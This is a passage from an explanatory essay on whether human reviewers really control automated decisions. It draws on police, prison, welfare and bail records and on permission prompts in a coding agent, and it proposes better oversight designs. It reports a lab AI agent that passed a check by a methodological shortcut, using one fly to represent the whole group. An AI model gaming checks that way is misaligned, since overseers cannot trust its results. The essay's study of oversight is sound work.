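| Better decisions than the system alone | Accuracy with the reviewer minus accuracy without her | Which of the other conditions has failed, and how serious each mistake is |

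## What do records from real deployments show about how often people overrule systems?

Organisations seldom publish seeded error tests or stop drills from their daily work. They mostly record how often people changed a system's recommendation, and this count alone can't distinguish a good overseer from a bad one. The records are much more informative in the few cases where researchers have found something to compare the decisions with, such as what defendants did after a judge released them.

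### Spain, Catalonia and Poland

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner will suffer it again. An officer enters her answers in a standard questionnaire, and the software returns a risk level, which affects the protection she gets. The officer may raise that level by hand. According to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that began in 2021, officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases.

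The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data. Spain's interior ministry had refused Eticas access to its databases. In a press report in the AI Incident Database, ministry sources objected that 31 interviews were far too few to judge a system that had made more than five million assessments since 2007. But officials have since given the 95% figure themselves, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The small number of interviews casts more doubt on Eticas' finding that officers raise even fewer scores when they feel overworked, and Eticas concedes that its sample was not representative.

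If officers raised 5% of five million assessments, they made about 250,000 changes. The published rate does not measure how many of these were right. According to ministry figures, about 8% of women whose risk VioGén rated negligible, and 14% of those it rated low, later reported further harm. These percentages are not error rates, because a low risk is still a risk, police protection may have prevented some attacks, and some women will not have reported further attacks.

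The Star also describes a judicial review of 98 killings, in which 55 of the women (56%) had a negligible or low score. Judging the tool by this figure requires knowing what share of all the women assessed got such scores. If it was more than 56%, the women who were killed had, as a group, been rated at higher risk than usual, and if it was less, at lower risk. Judging the officers would also require separating the scores they raised from those they left unchanged.

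Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent. Professionals interview each prisoner at least every six months and enter their findings on preset risk factors, and the software uses these to calculate a high, medium or low risk. The professionals can disagree with the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluation seems to match it in the great majority of cases. Some of this agreement is expected because the software relies on the professionals' findings.

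Eticas complained that the Catalan authorities had released only one detailed study of RisCanvi and reoffending. The study covered 410 prisoners who had been on temporary release in 2010, and 42.7% of those rated at high or medium risk of a violent offence did not reoffend. The audit firm Dribia later examined justice ministry data from 2015 to 2020 and found no serious discriminatory bias by age, gender or nationality, according to Euronews (2024). But it found that RisCanvi underestimated the risk of young people and women harming themselves. In Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*, the justice department, citing an external audit it commissioned in 2023, puts the tool's success rate at 75% to 80%. The computer scientist Carlos Castillo Ocaranza and his colleagues found RisCanvi about as accurate as human experts and more lenient.

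These findings concern the tool and do not show whether staff improved the results the few times they departed from it.

Clerks in Poland's job centres reportedly changed very few of the profiles that software assigned to unemployed people. Profiling began in 2014. The government presented it as a way to standardise assessments and limit officials' discretion, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. The software sorted each person into one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that 2% of people got the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third, and that the rules made profiles difficult to change. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, based its own report on statistics from 100 labour offices and on interviews with officials and unemployed people.

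The low number of changes did not mean that staff trusted the profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. An overseer with no automation bias may therefore still accept nearly everything because disagreeing is too much trouble.

Counting overrides also misses much of the clerks' influence. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 set answers, and a clerk could change the profile without overriding anything by choosing which one to record for a vague reply. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* found that using the software required a great deal of discretion, although the government had introduced it to reduce discretion. The Spanish and Catalan records also miss this kind of influence, because police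 officers and prison staff enter the information the software uses to calculate risk.

Nobody could have judged whether the Polish clerks' changes were right, because there was no sound profile to compare them with. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* (2021) that the tool used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of their results. The government eventually decided to scrap the tool.

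### Bail judges

When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out how the defendant would have behaved if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated these missing outcomes using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020.

A risk tool recommended releasing about 84% of the defendants and detaining the rest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. The legal aim was to release most people while minimising misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new offence before the case ended.

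A judge might override the tool only because she wants to release more people than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that this difference in policy would not count as a mistake.

1. They calculated the share of defendants that each judge released, and the share of those released who then committed misconduct.
2. They worked out whom the algorithm would have released if it had released the same share, starting with the lowest risk scores.
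3. They estimated how many of those people would have committed misconduct, including the ones whom a judge had in fact detained.

The third step relies on the court's rota, which assigned people arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less by chance, so the judges saw similar mixes of people. Some judges released nearly everybody. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. The result, 14.7%, is the estimated misconduct rate if the judges had released everyone. The researchers repeated this for defendants below each risk score to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at lower release rates.

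At the judges' actual release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Because the judges released 83% of defendants, this means about two more people committing misconduct per hundred cases. An estimated 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, while 90% did worse than it and 69% did worse than picking people at random. These are shares of judges, not of overrides, so a judge who did worse overall may still have made many good overrides.

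The 69% is the least certain of these figures, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The average result looks just as odd, because 15.9% of the people the judges released committed misconduct, slightly more than the 14.7% estimated for releasing everyone. That gap is not much larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate, so it is safer to conclude that the judges' selection achieved little than that it did harm.

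The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference in their results seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Skill was fairly stable, since a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped predict her results in the second.

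These judges had little chance to learn more than the algorithm. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The conclusions also assume that the judges were trying to prevent misconduct. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, which makes it less likely that the worse judges were pursuing a different legal goal.

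A follow-up study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that override rates can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the defendants. Judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, while misconduct hardly changed.

### A fault that staff worked around

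Call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation, with the help of a tool that combines hundreds of data items into one risk score. At one point the tool miscalculated its inputs on families' earlier contact with child welfare services, so some of the scores they saw were wrong.

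De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to study whether people can tell when a machine is wrong. They compared the scores workers saw with the ones the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow a score when the fault had made it wrong. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, workers' decisions matched the correct score better than the displayed one, even though they had not seen the correct score.

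*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* explains that the workers could resist the wrong scores because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the administrative records themselves. The family's history was still correct in those records, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out, so a worker who checked them could see earlier problems that the score had missed. The workers resisted the wrong scores even though the county's guidelines strongly encouraged them to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

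The researchers knew what the score should have been, but even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about whether a child is in danger. A worker who knows the family's real history can improve on a score based on incorrect history without being any better than the tool when it works properly. The bail judges had the harder task of improving on a tool that was working as designed. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that overseers are more useful for catching a machine's factual mistakes than for second-guessing its predictions. If so, a benefits reviewer who can open the file has a fair chance of spotting that the software overlooked a medical certificate, but she may do no better than the software at predicting whether a claimant will find work by spring.

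### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post by Anthropic, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic was measuring its own product and published both figures in posts promoting "auto mode", a setting in which software, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions.

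Most of the prompts probably deserved approval, as Anthropic accepts. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, so they were capable of saying no. The 97% figure also excludes commands that ran without a prompt. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

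To measure how reliable the approvals were, Anthropic had a research vendor run what was in effect a seeded error test. In each of 1,053 sessions, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor's paid testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected 6 that auto mode allowed.

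The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been more careless than someone protecting a real project. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what. Anthropic's post doesn't include the rate at which they rejected safe commands. If it was as low as the rate at which real users reject prompts, at most 3%, their sensitivity (*d*′) would be at least 0.78, close to the hurried benefits reviewer's 0.80.

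Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted commands because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

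### From approving to interrupting

People change how they supervise the agent as they get used to it. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company examined the habits of users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more while it was working, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

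Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The two rates are not enough to show which reading is right, because nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption.

The reasons for interrupting give some support to Anthropic's view. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct the agent or add missing context in about 3% of turns.

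The rise could have other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. The averages do not establish that the users who stopped approving are the ones who interrupt. If all sessions had the same number of turns and 40% of them ran without approvals or interruptions, an interruption rate of 15% in the rest would still produce the overall 9%. Separate rates for the two kinds of session would rule out this unlikely extreme.

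Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this fall as good news too. Both interpretations may be right, since a better agent needs less correction and a more experienced user notices sooner when correction is needed, but then the intervention count is as ambiguous as an override rate.

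Whether people lose control by switching from approving each step to interrupting the agent depends on what it can damage before they react. Most coding mistakes are reversible, because programmers keep earlier versions of their work and can test the new one. A user who ignores hundreds of routine prompts but rejects a bad plan and stops the agent when it heads in the wrong direction is probably using her attention well. She also loses little if, late in the session, approving each step would have caught only one dangerous command in twenty. But interrupting can't prevent the damage from a single command that deletes a company's database, because the damage is done once the command runs. Approval beforehand is the only human control over actions like that, and the results with planted commands suggest that long runs of harmless prompts make it ineffective.

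Coding is also unusually easy to supervise in this way. Anthropic cautions that the shift may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking an agent's work takes the same expertise as doing it. In its data on other companies' use of its models, a human was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, and Anthropic regards both figures as upper bounds.

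### What the records would have to contain

If the benefits office wanted its records to show whether its reviewer controls anything, it would have to log more than her decisions. For every claim, it would need:

- the information that went into the software, and any changes that staff made to it first
- the recommendation, and the version of the software that produced it
- which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long
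- her decision, with her reason, whether she agreed with the software or not
- when her decision took effect, and when it became too late to undo
- the right answer, where a later check or appeal established one

The first item would show the influence that the Polish, Spanish and Catalan counts leave out. The third would have settled much of the argument over review times at Cigna and in the Lavender reports, although a document can be open on a screen while its reader isn't paying attention to it.

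The last item takes the most time to collect. Appeals cover too few claims to supply it, so the office would have to pick claims at random, including ones where the reviewer accepted the recommendation, and have someone else decide them without seeing the recommendation or her answer. The hurried reviewer accepts about 565 recommendations a day, of which 24 are wrong. If the office spent 20 hours rechecking 100 accepted recommendations, it would expect to find about 4 mistakes and could conclude only that she misses between 9 and 56 a day. Rechecking 500 would take 100 hours and narrow the range to between 16 and 36.

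Assigning claims to reviewers at random would take almost no effort. Each reviewer would then get a similar mix of easy and hard claims, as the bail judges did, and the office could compare reviewers' results fairly. Without random assignment, a reviewer who gets the hard claims may look worse than a colleague who never opens a file.

For an AI agent, the log should also include every action that ran without a prompt. When a user interrupts the agent, the log should record what it had already done and whether anyone could reverse it. For example, a record that a user stopped the agent at 3:42 is of little use if it omits that the agent deleted the files at 3:41.

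## Which changes give people back control, and what do they cost?

The benefits office could get more from its reviewer without hiring anyone, by changing which files she reads. She currently skims all 600. She could instead give 40 a full 12-minute review and let the other 560 recommendations take effect without her signature. She could pick the 40 at random or take those ranked most likely to be wrong.

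The table below uses the same rates as before. A skim catches 20% of mistakes, a full review catches 80%, and either way she overturns 5% of the correct recommendations she looks at. The ranking puts half of the day's mistakes in its top 40 files.

| How she spends the day | Mistakes in the files she looks at | Mistakes she corrects | Correct decisions she overturns | Wrong decisions that go out |
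|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skims all 600 | 30 | 6 | 28.5 | 52.5 |
| Fully reviews a random 40 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 30.3 |
| Fully reviews the 40 riskiest | 15 | 12 | 1.25 | 19.25 |

The software alone would get 30 claims a day wrong, and only the ranked review reduces that number. When a reviewer reads random files, 19 in 20 recommendations are right, and her false alarms slightly outnumber her corrections. Among the ranked files, three in eight recommendations are wrong, so nine in ten of her overrides correct a mistake. With ranked files, one reviewer does about as well as fifteen who read every file using the best possible threshold. Those fifteen would leave 19 wrong decisions a day.

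In exchange, the office has to stop saying that a person decides the other 560 claims. In the EU, it would need one of the exceptions to Article 22 to let the system decide them alone.

### How good does the ranking have to be?

The ranked review works this well only if mistakes are 7.5 times as common in the top 40 files as in the whole pile. Some rankings do better. In an audit of hiring software, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that reviewing the top-ranked 5% of decisions found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random selection. But that ranking was used to find only bias, and a benefits office makes many kinds of mistake.

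A more ordinary ranking uses the software's own confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at Google DeepMind, with an AI that judged whether 1,918 sentences were factually accurate. It was wrong about 236 of them. The 280 sentences it was least confident about, 15% of the total, contained about 111 of those mistakes, or 47%. That made mistakes about three times as common in this group as in the whole set. With the same increase, the office's 40 files would contain about 6 mistakes and the reviewer would correct 5. About 27 wrong decisions would still go out each day.

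A ranking can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose an update makes the software misread a new type of tenancy agreement, so that 30 more recommendations a day are wrong. If the ranking treats these files like any others, about one of them will reach the reviewer each day. If it uses the software's confidence scores, and the misread files get high scores, she will see none. The number of mistakes will have doubled, but she will still correct about 12 a day, so her record will look as good as before.

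For this reason, *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) recommends giving a random share of cases a full review. An AI tends to repeat the same mistake across many cases, whereas people's mistakes vary. If the reviewer took 30 files from the top of the ranking and 10 at random, she would correct at most three fewer of the familiar mistakes each day, but she would catch her first misread tenancy agreement after about three days on average.

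Checking the claims most likely to be wrong is also not always the best use of her time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance that the output is wrong, the impact of an error, the resources needed for review and whether the reviewer can correct the error. Suppose one claim has a 40% chance of being wrong and $200 at stake, but the deciding document is at another agency, so she would correct a mistake only 10% of the time. Spending twelve minutes on that file would prevent $8 of expected harm. If another claim has a 15% chance of being wrong and $1,000 at stake, and she would correct a mistake 80% of the time, the same twelve minutes would prevent $120.

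In the paper's own benchmark, the two ranking methods scored almost the same on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by review value did better on another measure, which depended on assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer can fix.

Reading fewer files may also be better for morale. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or making sure borderline answers were marked fairly. Some also liked concentrating on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, although those are unlikely to contain the mistakes.

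### Slowing the reviewer down

A reviewer with 12 minutes for a file can still let the system's recommendation influence her judgment. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi propose "strategic friction" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* to make people think at the right moments. An overseer might record her own view before she sees the system's, or choose whether to see the system's answer. The interface might prompt her to say what evidence would change her mind, or require an explicit check before a consequential step.

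Such measures aim to restore self-control and epistemic access, but experiments on them have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that they have reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But three versions failed when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent, particularly among those who did not much enjoy effortful thinking. Forming a view first did not help in the heart-sound experiment either. A pause gives people an opportunity to think, but it doesn't give them new evidence or better knowledge of the subject.

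People also dislike being slowed down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which the measures that most reduced over-reliance were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. A supplier that competes on customer satisfaction has a reason to leave these measures out.

The extra time depends on where the office adds friction. One extra minute on each of 600 claims would take ten hours, which is longer than the reviewer's day. On the 40 files she reads in full, it would take 40 minutes, so she would read about three fewer. The office should add friction when she agrees with the system as well as when she disagrees, whereas the Home Office adds it only for disagreement.

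### Time and authority to refuse

None of this helps a reviewer whose manager can raise her workload at will. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load for each reviewer that varies with the risk of the cases. When the work exceeds that limit, the organisation would have to delay decisions, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

Suppose the benefits office caps full reviews at 40 a day but its ranking marks 60 files as too risky to go out unread.

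- Delay costs nothing in wages, but the queue grows by 20 files a day. After a five-day week, 100 people are waiting, so this suits only a temporary peak.
- A second reviewer for half the day costs $120, at the $30 an hour assumed earlier.
- Slowing the software by a third brings the number of risky files down to 40, but 200 claimants a day then wait longer, most of whom had nothing wrong with their claims.

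A cap makes managers choose between these costs openly, instead of leaving the reviewer to read less of each file.

She also needs permission to leave a claim unsigned. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, want organisations to specify who may halt an AI agent, revoke its access, require it to rerun a task or contest its output before anyone relies on it. They insist that this work be a recognised part of someone's job, with time and training for it. Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer should not be someone who benefits when the output is approved, and that employers should drop targets that penalise scrutiny. Software companies cannot make these changes, because the changes concern the overseer's causal power and motives inside her own organisation.

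### What the overseer can see

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into knowledge of what a system can and cannot do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it fails. Knowledge and observation roughly correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and control and intervention to what they call causal power. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed mostly provide ways to intervene, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

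Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those figures across the group. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at nearly the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

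Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. In a study that Passi and Singh cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The record was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read.

Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing people a few well-chosen cues. The lead researcher in the laboratory plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which alternate when it walks. If the lines did not alternate, he knew at a glance that the analysis had gone wrong. But the plot would still look plausible if an agent attached every label to the wrong video frame, which could happen when it passed data between programming languages that count from zero and those that count from one.

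Choosing such cues and giving an agent good instructions beforehand both take an expert in each task. The agent could misinterpret the task if scientists left the method open, but spelling out every step meant doing much of the thinking they had hoped to delegate. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with brief ones, but they made it more expensive to run.

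This evidence comes from one laboratory, where people were testing agents and had good reason to look closely. It shows how a correct answer can hide a bad method, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

### Keeping the reviewer able to judge

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about unused skills to AI agents, and add that the damage could spread to the system itself. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train later versions on it. A tired overseer approves whatever sounds fluent and confident, so training on her approvals may make systems better at sounding fluent and confident, which would make their mistakes even harder for her to see. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and have not measured it.

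Mitchell and colleagues propose compulsory breaks, shifts, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work to reduce tiredness. They would also have people regularly do the underlying task without AI to preserve their skill. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly suggests keeping some decisions for humans. Critics may reply that people will adapt to AI agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust.

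The benefits office could fit some of this practice into time it has already set aside. If the reviewer decided her ten random files before seeing the software's recommendations, the same two hours would keep her in practice and show how well she judges claims by herself. The files would still reveal new kinds of mistake. The sources include no trial showing how much practice is enough, so the office would have to monitor whether her unaided accuracy held up.

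Managers might also monitor signs of flagging attention, such as reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or an overseer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that an employer could use it for other purposes, and that Goodhart's law applies to it.

### AI that helps people find faults

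The most promising results of the past year or so come from tools that find the relevant evidence for a reviewer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a court with a problem much like the benefits office's. A creditor suing over a debt can ask the Superior Court of Los Angeles for a default judgment if the person being sued does not respond. Court staff receive up to 30,000 of these requests a year, and have about four minutes for each one to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages.

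The researchers audited 188 cases where the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them a major defect should have prevented any judgment, and in 10% the court should have awarded less. Their tool recommends whether to treat each requirement as satisfied and links its reasons to passages or tables in the file, so that the reviewer can check them.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students carried out reviews, half with the tool and half without. With the tool, their accuracy on the average requirement was about 5.3 percentage points higher, and they took about 26% less time. The next table shows how they dealt with different kinds of defect, using counts calculated from the published rates.

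| Defect | Defective cases | Caught without the tool | Caught with the tool | Sound cases accepted, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 | 82%, 91% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 | 93%, 91% |
| Needs an amended claim | 44 | 38 | 39 | 69%, 82% |

The tool helped students catch six more excessive amounts, but only one more of the most serious defects. Much of the benefit came from fewer false alarms, which matter a great deal when most cases are sound. Students with the tool were also slightly more accurate than the tool alone on most requirements, although the difference was not statistically significant. They caught most of the tool's wrong recommendations but followed some of them.

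The students had a checklist and ten minutes for each case, so they worked in better conditions than the staff do. Lack of time may not be the court's only problem. In a sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court had rejected none of the six. If staff habitually approve everything, a tool can correct that only if they act on what it finds.

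Other experiments suggest that leaving out the tool's verdict may help people avoid its mistakes. Jain and colleagues showed people different parts of an AI's work on sentences that the AI was unsure about. Seeing search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong.

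*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on 122 questions that were hard for an AI. Seeing the AI's top two answers improved people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

The court's tool helped even though it showed its verdicts, probably because it was right about most requirements and its users could quickly check a date or an amount once they had the page. This fits the five studies of 731 people cited in *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. For the benefits office, this suggests a tool that takes the reviewer straight to the hospital letter. On the riskiest files, where the software is often wrong, the screen should probably hide the recommendation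 until she has read the evidence.

Dividing the work between AI and people further improved accuracy. The AI in Jain and colleagues' study was right about 87.7% of all the sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, and to 91.3% when they also saw the evidence. The researchers chose the cut-off from the same data, so the gain may be slightly inflated. They also used the majority view of several raters for each sentence, which multiplies the labour.

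### Who checks the tool?

The search results and quotations no longer helped when the researchers later drew on the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Showing these raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them perform worse than they did alone. An office that tests a tool on new staff and never retests it could therefore keep using it after it starts to do harm.

Links to evidence help the reviewer check what the tool found, but not what it overlooked. If the tool misses the hospital letter and she reads only the pages it links to, she will miss the letter too. Her 12-minute review may then be no more of an independent check than signing without any review.

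Having a separate AI check the first one's decisions can help. In a simulation of AI agents that allocate scarce resources, *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) found that an agent auditing its own decisions flagged well under 1% of them, while a separate auditor flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy it was checking. The extra flags were not necessarily correct, but an auditor that almost never objects to its own work is of little use. When the load rose, the separate auditor reached far fewer cases, though it judged those about as well as before. Checking the riskiest cases first recovered part of the loss.

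People still have to check whichever AI comes last in the chain. They can plant known mistakes to see whether the tool flags them, and read a random sample of files without its help. Someone also has to update the tool when the rules change. Several Los Angeles judges, for example, are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules. Worledge and colleagues see no solution yet to the risk that courts will become locked in to their software.

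### Oversight at more than one level

A reviewer who corrects a wrong refusal helps one claimant, but if she cannot tell anyone why the software got it wrong, she may correct the same mistake every day. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Susanne Gaube, Markus Langer and colleagues address this by separating oversight into at least three layers.

| Layer | What people do there | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
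| Real-time | Correct or stop single outputs before they do harm | The reviewer changes a refusal before the letter goes out |
| Systemic | Look for patterns over many outputs, and redesign or retrain the system | An analyst traces a run of wrong refusals to an old table of rent limits |
| Compliance | Enforce legal and contractual duties | A legal officer requires the supplier to correct the table |

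People in one layer of oversight should pass on problems they cannot solve. The office can then use what the reviewer learns, and the director has duties as well as the reviewer. This adds salary costs and can blur responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for planning oversight to a hiring system, they found a risk that each of the two designated overseers would leave problems to the other. They also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises helped people think through who should do what, but did not test whether the arrangements reduced harm.

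Systemic oversight can need fairly little human effort because it works from samples. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that learns which tasks most need human checks. It estimated results as accurately as spreading checks evenly, with up to 22.7% fewer checks in one comparison but only up to 4.5% fewer in another.

### Should people check decisions or systems?

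Some writers would move most human effort to the systemic layer. In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer (2026), who runs cyber defence for a small island state, compares human review of every decision to an 1865 British law that required someone to walk 60 yards ahead of a motor vehicle with a red flag. He accepts that AI can repeat one error at scale, but thinks testing before release, live monitoring and automatic cut-outs control this risk better than a person reviewing every decision. He would also have a genuinely different AI model review the work.

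The office's figures support him. Its reviewer makes the results worse by skimming 600 files. A reviewer also has to find 12 new mistakes every morning, whereas if an analyst spent a week tracing 10 of the 30 daily mistakes to one outdated table, correcting the table would spare 10 people a day from then on.

The opposing view is that a person who stands to lose their income is owed an individual judgement by another person. A claimant who missed a deadline because she was nursing a dying parent may be the only such case that year. Her case will not appear in any test set or be visible in monthly totals, but a person who listened to her would understand it at once. In a resolution that Palmer quotes, the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after they have felt the effects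 of a decision.

This is partly a claim about respect, so a low error rate cannot refute it. But it supports giving claimants a hearing, which a 48-second signature does not provide. If the office gave each of its 300 daily refusals a 12-minute review that included a call to the claimant, it would need 60 hours of work, or seven and a half reviewers, at $1,800 a day. If these reviews were no more accurate than the full reviews above, they would correct 12 of the 15 wrong refusals but also turn about 14 correct refusals into payments. The hearings would then be worthwhile only if refusing someone who is entitled to help is worse than paying someone who is not. Most people would probably say it is, and a reviewer should also learn more from a good hearing than from the file alone.

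The two sides are closer than they seem, because Palmer concedes that for a small class of decisions that seriously affect someone, the right control is a person who can hear from whoever is affected and change the outcome. Refusing a benefit surely belongs in that class, but choosing which claim to process first probably does not. The two sides still disagree about how many decisions belong there, and whether the hearing must come before the decision takes effect.

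Green takes the stricter position that a system people cannot oversee should not be deployed. An agency would have to show that its oversight works before using the software, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The rule also covers cases where meaningful oversight is not achievable, which Gaube and colleagues leave open. It is most persuasive where a wrong action is irreversible and nobody can check it in time.

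If an agency bans a useful system, people lose its benefits. Without its software, the office would need fifteen people to decide 600 claims a day. If each were right 80% of the time alone, like the reviewer in the earlier example of appropriate reliance, they would get 120 claims a day wrong, compared with 30 with the software. If they were right 97% of the time, they would get only 18 wrong. An agency therefore has to measure how well its staff decide unaided before it can say what people would lose under a ban.

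The office could also restrict the software to decisions people can safely leave to it, by letting it approve claims but never refuse them. The 300 recommended payments would go out at once, including about 15 that should not be paid, and the seven and a half reviewers would decide the rest. That would cost half as much as doing without the software, and nobody would lose their benefit unless a person had considered the claim.
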